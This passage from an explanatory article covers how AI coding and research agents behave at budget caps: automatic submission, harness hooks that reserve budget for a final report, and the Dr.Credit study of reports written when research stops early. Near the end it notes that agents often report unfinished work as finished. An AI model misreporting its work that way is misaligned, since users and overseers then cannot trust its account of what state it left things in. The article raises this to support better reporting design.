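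Few of those solutions came from automatic submission. Yang and colleagues report that the agent submitted 93% of its solved tasks before exhausting the budget, compared with 69% of all tasks. If those shares apply to the full set, about 710 runs reached the cap, and about 20 of them (3%) had fixed the bug, compared with about 17% of the other runs. *SWE-Effi* (2025) later found that coding agents used excessive resources while stuck on tasks they couldn't solve.

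The rule still helps on a benchmark, because those 20 or so tasks would otherwise have scored zero and submitting them uses no tokens. In real use, a bad submission can do harm. If the cap interrupts the renaming task after five of the eight files, automatic submission delivers the broken program. SWE-agent's editor discards edits that contain certain errors, such as invalid syntax, but all five edits could pass that check. A safer rule would be to submit the last commit that passed its tests and attach the later edits separately, though this works only if the agent has made such a commit.

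When Anthropic's current coding harness returns an error at a cap, it doesn't submit anything automatically. The agent's edits stay in the files, and Anthropic says the error includes a session number that the developer can use to resume the run with its full history. If the agent delegated work to other agents, their spending counts toward the cap, and the harness stops any still running in the background. Their unfinished edits may also be in the files, which is another reason for a report.

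### Keeping enough budget for a report

An agent can write a report only if the harness leaves it enough budget. Anthropic's task budgets prompt the agent for a closing summary but don't enforce the limit, so a developer who needs a firm cap has to reserve budget for the report separately. The simplest way is to stop all tool use at a chosen point and give the agent one more turn to write it.

In Anthropic's harness, a developer can reserve part of the budget for a final report by adding a hook, a small program that inspects each tool call and can reject it. Once the remaining budget falls below the reserve, the hook would reject every call with a message asking for the report. The wording of that message matters, because Claude typically responds to a rejected call either by trying a different approach or by reporting that it couldn't proceed. The developer also has to allow one turn for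 the report when setting the turn cap. Alternatively, the developer can let the run hit its cap, then resume it without tools and with a small extra allowance for the report. Anthropic documents these features but doesn't report testing them for this purpose.

The tokens reserved for the final report have to cover more than its length. If the cap counts input tokens, a 5,000-token report at the end of a 100,000-token conversation uses 105,000 tokens, though providers charge less for recently processed text. The harness also has to stop tool use early enough that one long tool result can't use up the reserve. An agent that stops because it judges the task impossible needs less protection, since it usually has budget left to explain why.

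In *Dr.Credit*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how good such reports are when research stops early. They trained two versions of Qwen3-8B to search the web and write reports. Both earned a reward for the quality of the final report, and the Dr.Credit version also earned credit for each research turn that added new evidence toward the grading criteria.

The researchers then limited both agents to 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 or 14 research turns on 128 questions. When an agent reached its limit, it could no longer use tools and wrote its report from the question and everything it had collected. The report didn't count toward the limit, so the agent didn't have to save a turn for it. Another model graded each report out of 100.

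The Dr.Credit version scored higher than the other version at all seven limits. It scored 67.69 after eight turns, while the other version's best score at those limits was 66.41, after 12 turns. In the main test, which allowed up to 20 turns including the report, the Dr.Credit version scored 70.6 and the other scored 67.4. Stopping the Dr.Credit version after eight turns therefore lowered its score by only about three points.

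This may be partly because it found useful evidence sooner. By the researchers' measure, it had collected more after six turns than the other version had after eight. An agent that does the most informative work first has more to report whenever it has to stop. But the researchers ran each agent only once per question at each limit. Also, because every run ended with a report, the test doesn't show how much the report adds compared with handing over the agent's notes.

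For agents of this kind, a reserve of 5,000 tokens would cover an average report, which was 4,600 to 4,900 tokens long late in training. Training with Dr.Credit required about 29 extra assessments by a grading model for each practice run, but total training time fell from 75 hours to 64 because the agent learned to finish its research in fewer turns.

### What the report should contain

The user or the next agent needs to know what the agent finished, what it checked, what remains open, and what state it left things in. For the renaming task, a short report could cover all four:

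| Question | Example |
|---|---|
| What is done? | Five of the eight files use the new name. |
| What did the agent check? | It ran all 40 tests after the fifth file, and 12 failed. |
| What is open? | Three named files still use the old name. |
| What state are things in? | The program doesn't run. The edits are not committed, and the last commit works. |

The report should distinguish work that failed from work the agent never started, so that the next agent knows what to debug and what to build. An example status file from Anthropic lists 200 tests, of which 150 pass, 25 fail and 25 are not started. A separate progress note identifies the failure to investigate first in the next session and includes an instruction not to remove tests.

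Since agents often report unfinished work as finished, the harness should supply as many of these facts as it can. It can list the changed files, the latest test results and the last commit from its own records, using almost no tokens. The agent still has to explain what remains and why. This format is only a recommendation, and it could be tested by measuring how quickly a person or a new agent can finish the job with and without it.

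The state of things includes anything the agent changed outside its own files, such as messages it sent, orders it placed or programs it left running. If the cut-off came during such an action, the report should list the outcome as unknown, so that the next agent checks before trying again rather than risk making the same payment twice.
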